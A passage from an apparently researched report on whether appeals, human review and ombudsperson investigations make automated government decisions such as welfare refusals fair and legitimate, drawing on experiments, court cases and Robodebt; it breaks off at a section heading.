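The third study does not support the obvious explanation that claimants worry more about wrongful refusals because they would suffer them. Raising the chance of a wrongful refusal by 50% made claimants 58 percentage points less likely to choose a program, and non-claimants 64 points less likely. The groups differed more over speed, which mattered less to claimants even though they would be the ones waiting for the money. Halving the wait made claimants 11 points more likely to choose a program, and non-claimants 19 points more likely. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may give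 priority to something that other people fail to recognise. The third study cannot identify it, because respondents could choose only between AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy.

The team also asked about half the participants in each study to answer as a member of the other group would. In the first study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. In the UK, participants earned £0.03 for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high, while claimants' error of 0.9 points was not significant. Non-claimants who had received other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not guess noticeably better.

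This matters to an agency that relies on general opinion polls. If a fifth of the population claims benefits and the gap is 5.9 points, the national average will be about 1 point below non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points above claimants'. Asking sympathetic non-claimants to speak for claimants would not fix this, because they tend to make the same mistake.

Officials may also overestimate how much a safeguard will reassure the public. *Algorithmic governance* (2025), an experiment on child protection in a Nordic country, found that transparency and human discretion both increased the perceived legitimacy of automated decisions, but more among public administrators than among citizens.

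### An appeal that people believed in

In the British study, researchers also told a random group of participants that claimants unhappy with the AI program's decision could appeal to a public servant. At the end, they asked all participants how far they believed that such an appeal was possible. Those told about the appeal believed it significantly more (β = 0.37), so they had evidently taken in the information.

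Offering an appeal hardly changed the preferences of the 739 people who answered for themselves. Its standardised effect (β) was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07, p = 0.210). In the same study, being a claimant lowered the average answer by 5.7 points (β = −0.09). If the two figures are on the same scale, the appeal added about 2 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to between 4 and 5. A large effect is therefore very unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

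According to *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's press release about the research, information about the appeal slightly increased trust without changing people's basic view of AI. The paper is the more reliable source, and its test of preferences found no significant change.

The result may be weak partly because participants were choosing between a public servant who would handle the claim from the start and an AI program with an appeal to a public servant. Anyone who wanted a human could choose one without first being refused and having to appeal. An appeal might matter more to claimants whose agency has already replaced its officials with AI, because they don't have that choice.

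Participants also said whether replacing public servants with each AI program would raise or lower their trust in the government. These answers closely followed their preferences, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. Lost trust was more closely connected with extra errors than with lost speed. People answered the two questions about each program one after the other, which probably made the correlations higher. The correlations also cannot show that making a program more acceptable would make people trust the government more.

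### A refused loan

The clearest evidence in favour of appeals comes from the loan experiment in which human oversight made no significant difference. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, an invented applicant whom a bank had refused a loan a few hours after an online application. Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, depending on the version. The team also varied whether the bank explained the refusal and whether an employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence. There were three possibilities for an appeal:

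- Kim could not contest the decision, because the bank lacked the time.
- Kim could object and send more information, and the same system would reassess the application.
- Kim could ask for a human who had not been involved before to make a new decision from the information already on file.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure on seven questions. Both kinds of appeal raised the average score. The effect was substantial, with the presence and type of appeal accounting for about 14% of the variation left after allowing for the other features. Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. An appeal raised scores by about the same amount whether or not an employee had overseen the first decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

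Some of this gain follows from how the researchers measured fairness. One of the seven questions asked whether the decision could be corrected, and participants could hardly give a high answer when the bank had just ruled out an appeal. Offering an appeal had by far the largest effect on this question. But it also improved answers about whether Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a reassessment by the same system and −0.65 with a new human decision. For influence over the outcome, the average was −1.69 without an appeal and about −1.2 or −1.3 with one. All these averages are negative, so participants still thought Kim had little say even with an appeal.

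The overall scores for the two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly, though participants rated human review higher on one question, about whether the procedure met ethical standards. Fairness ratings were a poor guide to which appeal could correct a mistake like Ruth Daly's. A reassessment with new information would let her send her payslip, but a new human reviewer would have only the same wrong income figure.

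Human oversight did slightly lower participants' ratings of consistency and freedom from bias, perhaps because they thought an employee might treat some applicants differently. Yet in their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read about the employee. A few wanted a human to make the final decision in every case. Others valued the speed of an automated answer, since a quick refusal would let Kim look for a loan elsewhere.

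These results about individual questions come from exploratory analysis, unlike the overall effect of an appeal. The experiment had 24 versions with about 11 people in each, so it gives much weaker evidence about particular combinations than about the difference between offering an appeal and offering none.

### Social media moderation

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against unfavourable social media moderation decisions in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the forms made users see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

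The users' written appeals suggest a reason. Some users argued that the particular decision was wrong, but others objected to the purpose of moderating content, to automation itself or to inconsistency across the system. Restoring one post would not answer these broader objections.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes a theoretical argument that fits this finding. Abiri sees credible review of decisions as one condition of legitimacy, alongside rules made in institutions people recognise and reasons they can follow. Platforms have imitated courts by hiring professional decision-makers and offering appeals. In Abiri's view, this can justify how platforms moderate content, but it cannot justify private companies having so much power over public speech.

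A benefit agency usually starts from a stronger position. Ruth does not dispute that parliament may set an income limit, and only wants the agency to apply it correctly. An appeal could settle that objection completely. It would do less for someone who thinks the limit itself is cruel, or that a government should not use software to decide who receives benefits. The social media result may therefore apply to some public decisions and not others, depending on what people object to.

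### Businesses, bad outcomes and unacceptable reasons

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) studied business decisions through nine online surveys of about 4,200 Americans in total. The decisions ranged from song recommendations to hiring and insurance claims. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions and rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, on a hidden scale from −100 to 100.

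An appeal to a review board raised ratings mainly when the outcome was bad for the person. The average rating of decisions with bad outcomes rose from −4 with no safeguard mentioned to 18 with an appeal. For good outcomes, it rose only from 33 to 36. The appeal roughly halved the gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes.

This 22-point gain compares ratings from separate surveys. In the survey that combined outcomes with several safeguards, an appeal scored only 8 points higher than a notice that a computer program had made the decision. Part of the 22-point gain may therefore come from mentioning any safeguard. Many of the decisions respondents rated were also about adverts and playlists, where an unfavourable outcome is much less serious than losing a month's rent.

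The reasons behind a decision affected ratings more than an appeal did. When the description said that race had played a part, ratings fell by roughly 40 to 47 points. In the surveys that included race or an arbitrary factor, the day of the week, an appeal scored only 1 or 2 points above a notice, which was not a significant difference. Decisions based partly on race that also had bad outcomes averaged −33 even with an appeal. This reaction is sensible, because an appeal lets one person escape a discriminatory result but the company can go on using race to decide about everyone else.

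Human oversight scored poorly in the business surveys. When respondents knew only the type of decision and the safeguard, having a professional oversee the program scored 6 points below a notice. In the survey that also gave the outcome, the two scored about the same.

The same two researchers found the opposite for government decisions. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) asked 294 Americans about software that chose which potholes to repair, how to fund schools, where to send police patrols, which health services patients received and which prisoners to release on parole. It did not test an appeal. Overall, oversight by a professional scored 11 points above a notice, and a notice scored 23 points above having neither. Oversight scored 19 points above a notice for parole and 13 for health services, but only 2 for potholes, a difference that was not statistically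 significant.

In the government descriptions, between 10% and 50% of the software's decisions were wrong, so respondents had a clear reason to want someone to check them. The business descriptions gave no error rate, which may help to explain the difference. Respondents may also have trusted a company's own overseer less than a government's, but neither study tested either explanation.

In the government study, each increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered the legitimacy rating by about 11 points. The average rating was 18 at an error rate of 10%, close to zero at 20%, and −26 at 50%. On these figures, an agency whose software is wrong 30% of the time would gain about 11 points of perceived legitimacy either by cutting the rate to 20% or by replacing a notice with an overseer. Cutting the error rate would also mean fewer people were refused by mistake.

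### Why the experiments disagree

The table shows the main results. Each experiment addressed a different question about a different kind of decision, so a single explanation is unlikely to account for all the results.

| Experiment | Kind of case | What people judged | Effect of an appeal | Effect of human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, UK study | Welfare | AI or a public servant | No significant change | Not tested |
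| Yurrita and colleagues | Loan | Fairness of the procedure | Clear gain | None detected |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Social media | Fairness, accountability, trustworthiness and control | No gain from any design | Not the subject of the test |
| Martin and Waldman | Business | Legitimacy | Gain, mainly for bad outcomes | None, or a loss compared with a notice |
| *Governing algorithmic decisions* | Government | Legitimacy | Not tested | Gain |

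Whether the outcome was bad explains part of the pattern. The loan applicant had just been refused, and in the business surveys an appeal helped mainly when the outcome was bad. The British participants were judging how an agency should handle an undecided claim, and a person who expects to qualify may give little thought to an appeal. But a bad outcome is not enough on its own, because an appeal did not help with the social media decisions, which were also unfavourable.

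The outcome of a decision can also affect its acceptance more than the procedure does. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, which varied who moderated the content, whether users could contest the decision and whether the result matched their preferences. Of these three factors, a result that matched users' preferences increased perceived legitimacy most consistently in both countries.

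An appeal may also sound better in a description than it proves in practice. The welfare, loan and business participants only read about one, while the social media experiment dealt with how users experienced contesting a decision. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* studied people who had tried to recover content or accounts that the platforms had removed, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, and found worrying gaps in the platforms' automated appeals. This fits the idea that people are disappointed once they use an appeal, but the people in that study had serious disputes with private companies and may not resemble other users. Nor can the idea explain the welfare result, because the British participants had never used the appeal that failed to change their minds.

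The difference between rating and choosing probably doesn't explain the differing results in general, because people were clearly more likely to choose a system that had an appeal in the permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues and the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues. It could still matter when comparing the loan participants, who rated fairness, with the British participants, who said whether they preferred AI or a public servant, since people can consider a procedure fairer and still not want it.

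Whether people could compare systems with and without an appeal may matter more. In both of those experiments, respondents often saw the two side by side. In the British welfare study, each participant saw the appeal in either all 20 combinations or none, so they could notice changes in speed and errors but not in the appeal. The appeal might have had a larger effect if they had seen both versions. This would not explain the loan result, because each of those participants also saw only one version.

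The loan experiment did differ in telling people in the no-appeal group that the bank would not let Kim contest the decision because of time constraints, which may have struck them as insulting. Several other large effects also involve an explicit denial. Horvath and colleagues showed respondents systems with "no appeal" listed as a feature. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the government less after reading that citizens could hardly challenge its AI. In Waldman and Martin's government survey, the version without safeguards stated that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight. Dong and colleagues describe their treatment as making the appeal explicit, so people in the comparison group may have assumed that they could appeal anyway.

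If so, most people expect to be able to appeal against a public decision, and would react strongly to losing that right but only mildly to being told they have it. This would explain most of the welfare, loan and permit results, though the social media experiment is hard to explain this way. Researchers could test the idea with three groups: one told that there is an appeal, one told that there is none, and one told nothing about appeals. If the explanation is right, the first and last groups should give similar answers, and the group told there is no appeal should be much more negative.

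People may also doubt that an appeal will work. The British participants believed that a claimant could appeal to a public servant, but the researchers did not ask whether they thought the public servant would listen, change a wrong decision or do so in time. In the loan experiment, ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome stayed negative even with an appeal. South Africans who know how few grant appeals succeed could likewise believe that the tribunal exists but expect nothing from it. A direct test would vary only the appeal's success rate and speed.

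If claimants do not know they can appeal, an agency can write a clearer letter. If they know but expect to lose, a clearer letter will help only if appeals actually correct mistakes, and the agency would do better to publish how many appeals succeed and how long they take.

### Trust after harm

Most of the experiments above measured whether people would accept a system they had just read about as legitimate. Restoring legitimacy is harder, because the people affected have already seen the system fail. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare debts that many recipients did not owe, and in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. People who went through either have reasons for distrust that survey participants lack, because they know how the agency behaved when it was wrong and how long it took to admit the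 error.

None of the experiments above measured trust before a harm, after it and again after redress, so they cannot show whether refunds or compensation restored trust among people harmed by Robodebt or the Dutch affair. Dong and colleagues mention Robodebt to explain why public preferences matter, but their participants judged future AI programs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how trust develops, and that news about people harmed by algorithms increasingly influences public opinion.

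A survey carried out after compensation would not be enough to fill this gap, as the invented figures below illustrate. They give average trust in an agency, from 0 to 10, for three groups of claimants.

| Group | Before the harm | After the harm | After the refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly charged and refunded | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrongly charged and still waiting | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Never charged | 6 | 5 | 6 |

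Trust among the refunded claimants rose by 2 points. It also rose by 1 point among those who were still waiting, perhaps because a new minister had apologised or the scandal had left the news. The refunds therefore added about 1 point, assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike. Trust among the refunded claimants was still 2 points below where it had started and 2 points below that of people whom the agency had never charged. A researcher who surveyed only the refunded claimants, and only once, would find a trust score of 4 but could not tell whether trust had risen or fallen, or whether the refunds had affected it.

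Real groups are seldom so alike. People who trust an agency least may be the least likely to apply for compensation from it or to answer a survey about it. The refunded group would then look more trusting than the harmed group as a whole. Asking people years later how much they used to trust the agency would not solve this, because the harm may have changed what they remember.

Dong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who lost trust in one government agency's AI also lost trust in other agencies' AI. A refund from the welfare office may do little to reassure someone who now worries about software at the tax office, and a study that asked only about the welfare office would miss that worry.

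An agency can offer redress by repaying the money, apologising, explaining what went wrong or changing the system, and these may not affect trust equally. Abiri argues that remedies should fix both the individual outcome and the rules behind it. If Ruth's agency paid her the missing housing benefit but left the software as it was, she could expect another refusal the next time she received back wages from her employer. If the agency sent her a sympathetic letter to try to win back her trust before it had corrected the software, she would be safer not believing the letter.

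## What a human reviewer needs in order to correct the machine

To reverse Ruth Daly's refusal, a reviewer has to find out that €2,100 of her income was back wages and have the power to pay her. Human review can still end in the same refusal if the reviewer cannot override the software, see the data behind the result or accept her payslip as evidence. The same can happen if the reviewer has no time, does not know how the software goes wrong, or is defending their own earlier decision.

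### Authority, information and evidence

Officials who cannot override the software, such as assessors in Australian aged care, can only report its mistakes to somebody else. Other officials can override it but have good reasons not to. France's Defender of Rights, drawing on the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, gives two in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). A manager may ask an official to justify rejecting the software's recommendation but not accepting it, and a mistake looks less negligent if the official made it by following the software. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking for a short written reason whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation.

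Suppose Ruth's reviewer has the power to change the decision, but the screen shows only an average income of €1,900, which doesn't look wrong. The reviewer needs to see the separate payments, because a single payment of €2,100 stands out beside wages of €1,200 a month. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case for Avola, a Dutch system that advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. If a check against government records returns old data, the caseworker has to notice, but a caseworker who believes that the program simply "implements the law" has little reason to look.

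An official who reads only an AI-generated summary cannot see what it left out. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the UK's safeguards against inaccurate information entering asylum decisions.

Explanations of the software's reasoning are less dependable than the data itself. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), these explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A dated list of Ruth's payments makes the refusal easy to check. A chart showing that income was the most important factor does not help with checking, and might only make the refusal look well founded.

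Even a complete payroll record may not show why Ruth's employer paid her the €2,100. She has to supply the reason, and the reviewer has to be free to consider it. South Africa's grant tribunal was not free to consider such information. European law also leaves this open. Guidance suggests that the GDPR's right to contest requires an internal review, but Lyons and colleagues note that it does not specify how to conduct one.

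### Time, training and independence

French universities admit students through a national platform, Parcoursup. Many rank applications with an algorithm, but an admissions board must still assess each one on its merits. Boards have about a month to do this. In 2018, Panthéon-Sorbonne University in Paris received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone. Reading each for five minutes would take over 1,200 hours, which would occupy nearly nine people full time for four weeks. The Defender of Rights calls the boards' task partly impossible and does not blame their members for turning to algorithms.

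Even a little extra effort can discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI and were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took more work. If an official can approve a refusal with one click but has to write two pages to reverse it, some wrong refusals will stand only because reversing them takes more work.

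Training is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence points against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. But the cadets were apparently at least as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, so whatever protected them did not make them better at using the AI in general. They also differ from the public in many ways besides training. A benefits official would probably find a warning about automation bias less useful than knowing that this program counts one-off payments.

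An agency can also require reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which makes people rely on it less. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports from a 2021 study that people prefer and trust designs that don't require this. An agency that lets its staff choose the design they like best may therefore end up with one in which they catch fewer mistakes.

Deciding first also gives the reviewer some independence from the original result. A reviewer who sees a refusal first may struggle to set it aside, and one who approved it has a reason to defend it. The Defender of Rights suggests giving the official the same task as the algorithm and, if their results differ, having the official choose between them. This would expose a faulty calculation, but not a mistake in the data that both used.

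### Whether officials defer to software

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first study, of 605 people, or the second, of 904. This does not show that they used the algorithm well, since they may have trusted both sources too much.

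The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it confirms a stereotype. The effect was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

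The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggested had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have differed from the public before the scandal. The researchers also warned that deference could grow as officials become used to AI.

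Human oversight gave less protection in a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others from a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study. Improving the AI therefore reduced bias that the overseers had not corrected. Their failure to correct it is understandable, because discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and a single recommendation to reject a woman may look reasonable.

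Other studies suggest that automation bias depends heavily on who is checking what. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that did not used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Where studies with similar experts did find automation bias, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other studies that found it paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A conscientious caseworker may do better than these workers, though perhaps not after reviewing hundreds of files in a day.

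### Nominal review in French schools

French law treats a decision as only partially automated if a person had a real influence on it. The Defender of Rights says that pressing a "confirm" key without checking anything does not count as real influence. This matters because French agencies may not base fully automated decisions on sensitive data such as health records.

The institution investigated a complaint about Affelnet, the system that helps assign pupils to upper secondary schools. In 2021 Affelnet rejected every choice made by a girl with good grades. Her parents asked for the data and found that her score for school assessments was 0.000. The authorities then corrected the error. A regional director was supposed to make the decision with a committee's help, but the education authority supplied no information showing that the committee had been involved. It said such a score could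 mean a pupil was absent or exempt. That would be very rare, and somebody should have asked why the score was there.

The Defender of Rights concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic and suspected that many others had been too. It had received only one complaint of this kind about Affelnet, so the scale is uncertain. But the girl's parents knew her grades were good and thought to ask for the file. A less confident family, or one whose child's score was wrong by only a few points, might never have discovered the mistake.

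The Defender of Rights wants binding criteria for what counts as human intervention. They could specify:

- when the official intervenes;
- whether the official checks the result for accuracy or has discretion to reject it;
- what the official considers besides the software's result;
- what staff, time and equipment the agency provides, and how it tests whether the intervention works.

The agency would settle these points before it started using the system. The official would also need to know the software's limits and consider whether the case was unusual. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treats it as a warning sign when officials approve a very high share of the software's results. The Defender of Rights accepts this but says that statistics alone are not enough. Officials should, after all, approve nearly all of the results if the software is nearly always right.

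The institution suggests a test from the legal scholar Liane Huttner in case criteria prove too difficult to write. A result that is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision would count as fully automated, whatever the official did afterwards. Ruth's €1,900 average would probably meet this test, because the limit is fixed at €1,500 and the official has nothing left to decide. She would then keep the safeguards for automated decisions even if an official had spent ten minutes on her file.

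### What an official must find out about the system

A 1976 case about schools in Tameside provides another way under English law to challenge a decision that an official made with software. A newly elected council had abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools and had little time to select the next year's pupils. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan because teachers were threatening not to help with the selection. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

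Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the same duty applies when AI materially influences an official's decision. The official should inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. An official in Ruth's case might have to ask whether the software was designed for people with irregular earnings, and how often its averages were wrong. This duty could partly fill the gap that Article 22C of the UK GDPR leaves for decisions with meaningful human involvement.

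The duty is not very demanding at present. Huq explains that public authorities mainly decide for themselves what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because when an official depends on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision. Craig's approach would give claimants more certainty but would require judges to adopt a new standard.

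Courts may already be moving in this direction in some areas. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in certain decisions to detain migrants. But claimants need to know that software played a part before they can make Huq's argument, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI affects them.

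### Oversight as an excuse for a faulty system

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and other official documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

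The argument is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so oversight does not provide the protection expected of it, but that expectation makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt. The official who approved the algorithm's results can then take the blame when it fails. Two US state supreme courts, in Indiana and Wisconsin, accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing partly because judges were free to decide how much weight to give them. If judges use that freedom badly, the courts relied on a safeguard that does not work.

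Green also criticises human intervention after an automated decision, because the harmed person has to ask for it and the reviewer may be no better than other people at evaluating the algorithm.

Green's evidence may understate how well experts can correct a machine. He himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Much of his other evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when they are made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Ruth's reviewer has to check a payslip, and people are likely to be much better at that.

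Another reply is to improve the oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits to detect officials who approve the software's recommendations faster than they could check them. Agencies would also monitor how often each official overrides the software, because never overriding it, or doing so at random, suggests that the official isn't really reviewing the recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly treats oversight as an organisational problem first and a screen design problem second.

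These measures could answer Green's first point but only part of his second. An audit might show that every official works carefully with a system the agency should never have bought. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

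Parcoursup partly supports this emphasis on the earlier choice. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a French university institute, wrote its own algorithm for ranking applicants, which compares a student's grades with the class average and favours students with grants. In 2023, students with grants made up 12% of those it considered eligible, compared with 5% under the education ministry's tool. A board member reviewing one application at a time would have had little chance of noticing that difference, let alone reversing it.

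### Overrides that add mistakes

An official who disagrees with the software may be wrong. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. In Kentucky, judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practices, so an early evaluation would have misrepresented the tool's effect.

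Whether overrides help depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of right decisions that the reviewer makes wrong. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*.

The table applies this to an invented reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong decisions but spoils 8% of right ones.

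| | All first decisions | Appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong before review | 100 | 400 |
| Mistakes corrected | 60 | 240 |
| Mistakes added | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong after review | 112 | 208 |

The same reviewer does harm when checking every decision but a great deal of good when hearing appeals, because appealed decisions are more often wrong. Appellants can also bring evidence, which should raise *c* and lower *h*. Green's criticism of oversight during the first decision may therefore not apply equally to a well-run appeal. Relying on appeals alone would still leave many errors uncorrected, since many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

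An agency can reduce bad overrides without banning all overrides. It could compare overrides across ethnic groups and have a second reviewer decide a sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's answer. A complete ban would guarantee consistency, but the agency would then refuse everyone with back wages.

### A second AI as the reviewer

Many people prefer a human reviewer, but their preference does not show which reviewer would be more accurate. Current AI models can read a payslip, compare it with the rules of a scheme and point out that the €2,100 should not count. They can also check the last of 14,777 applications as carefully as the first. But a second program that receives only the first program's average will repeat its mistake, and two models trained on similar data may miss the same errors.

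AI reviewers can also defer to other software. *Trusting the Tool* tested language models that use evidence from a separate analysis tool to look for security flaws in computer programs. It found that the models deferred to this evidence asymmetrically. It also tested remedies similar to those for people, including having the model verify the evidence independently and commit to an answer before seeing the tool's findings. An agency should therefore not assume that replacing the official with a model removes automation bias.

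Combining the two is hard. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with help from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such people meaningful assistance. If an AI reviewer tells an official that Ruth's refusal was correct, the official would have to disagree with both the reviewer and the original system to overturn it.

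None of these studies compared AI and human reviewers on real benefit appeals. An agency could do so using old cases whose facts are now certain, giving both reviewers the same file, rules and evidence. It would then measure how many wrong decisions each corrected and how many right ones each wrongly changed, overall and for different groups of claimants.

UK law would still require a human to be available on request for automated decisions covered by Article 22C. But an AI reviewer could check every refusal without waiting for a request, and send the doubtful ones to an official with the power to question the employer and pay the claimant.

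## Ombudspersons, from single complaints to an inquiry into the system

A reviewer who corrects Ruth Daly's income can pay her the housing benefit, but the software will keep counting other people's back wages as regular earnings. An ombudsperson can investigate the software and recommend that the agency correct it for everyone. The agency can refuse, or it can accept every recommendation while the worst fault stays in place, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

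### How an investigation works

An investigation usually starts with a complaint. Ombudspersons charge nothing, generally expect people to complain to the agency first, and can decline a case that another body should handle. If Ruth complained only that the agency was wrong to refuse her, the ombudsperson would probably send her to internal review or a tribunal. An investigation would be more likely if the agency had refused to tell her which income figure it used.

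The investigator then asks the agency for its account and documents. Australia's Ombudsman Act lets the Commonwealth Ombudsman make informal requests and, if necessary, compel officials to answer questions and hand over records. When software made the decision, the useful records include the rules it applies, test results, legal advice and a list of decisions that staff later corrected. Ruth would probably be unable to get most of these herself.

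Several complaints about one program can lead to an inquiry into the program itself. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2021) quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman's account of a later Robodebt investigation. The office repeatedly questioned Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, between November 2019 and November 2020. It also examined individual complaints about missing records, slow reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy, and used them as evidence for its report.

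An investigator can spot a pattern that the people complaining have not noticed. Suppose 30 people complain about unexpected refusals by Ruth's agency, and the investigator notices that 12 of them had recently received a one-off payment. The investigator can then ask the agency to search all its refusals for incomes that jumped in a single month. That search might turn up 4,000 cases, a scale that the complaints alone would not have revealed.

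Own-initiative investigations matter because some faults produce too few complaints for anyone to notice. One such investigation led to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's August 2025 report on automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Parliament had changed the law on cancellations, but the employment department had not changed its policies and processes to match. The press had also reported computer faults going back to 2018. Under one section of the law, the system had automatically cancelled the payments of 45 job seekers before the department paused such decisions in September 2024. So few people, spread across Australia, might never have made enough complaints to reveal the cause.

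The ombudsperson normally shows the agency a draft and lets it comment before publishing findings and recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman can find that an agency acted unlawfully, or that it acted lawfully but unreasonably or unjustly, so its grounds for criticism are broader than a court's. If the agency does too little in response, the Ombudsman can take the matter to the prime minister and then to Parliament.

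### Recommendations that do not bind

An agency can accept a recommendation, reject it or "note" it, which commits the agency to nothing. Ruth could not go to court to enforce a recommendation. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that agencies cooperate more readily with an investigator who cannot give orders, and that elected governments should decide how to spend public money. Both points are reasonable, but people who were harmed must still rely on the agency responsible to provide a remedy.

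Agencies accept most recommendations but are slower to carry them out. The Commonwealth and Australian Capital Territory (ACT) Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) covers investigation reports published between July 2019 and June 2021. The office made 77 recommendations in those reports, and agencies accepted 73 (95%). By the time of the review, they had implemented 32, or 44% of those they accepted. Agencies may have been partway through implementing some of the others, so the final share was probably higher.

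A more recent follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak Volume 13* (2026), found better results at a single agency. The National Disability Insurance Agency had accepted 12 of 14 recommendations on how it handles requests for assistive technology, and had carried out all 12. Its changes included simplifying the process and commissioning a new customer records system.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) records that the agencies responsible for the automatic payment cancellations also accepted the recommendations of August 2025. A second report, in December, covered cancellations under another section of the same law. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations that concerned it and noted that it shared responsibility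 for some with Services Australia. Shared recommendations are harder to follow up because each agency can be waiting for the other to act.

These counts give a recommendation to reword a letter the same weight as one to stop an unlawful practice. An agency that accepts nine minor changes and rejects the one important change has a 90% acceptance rate. The counts also cannot show whether the ombudsperson recommended the right things.

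### Robodebt and the 2017 report

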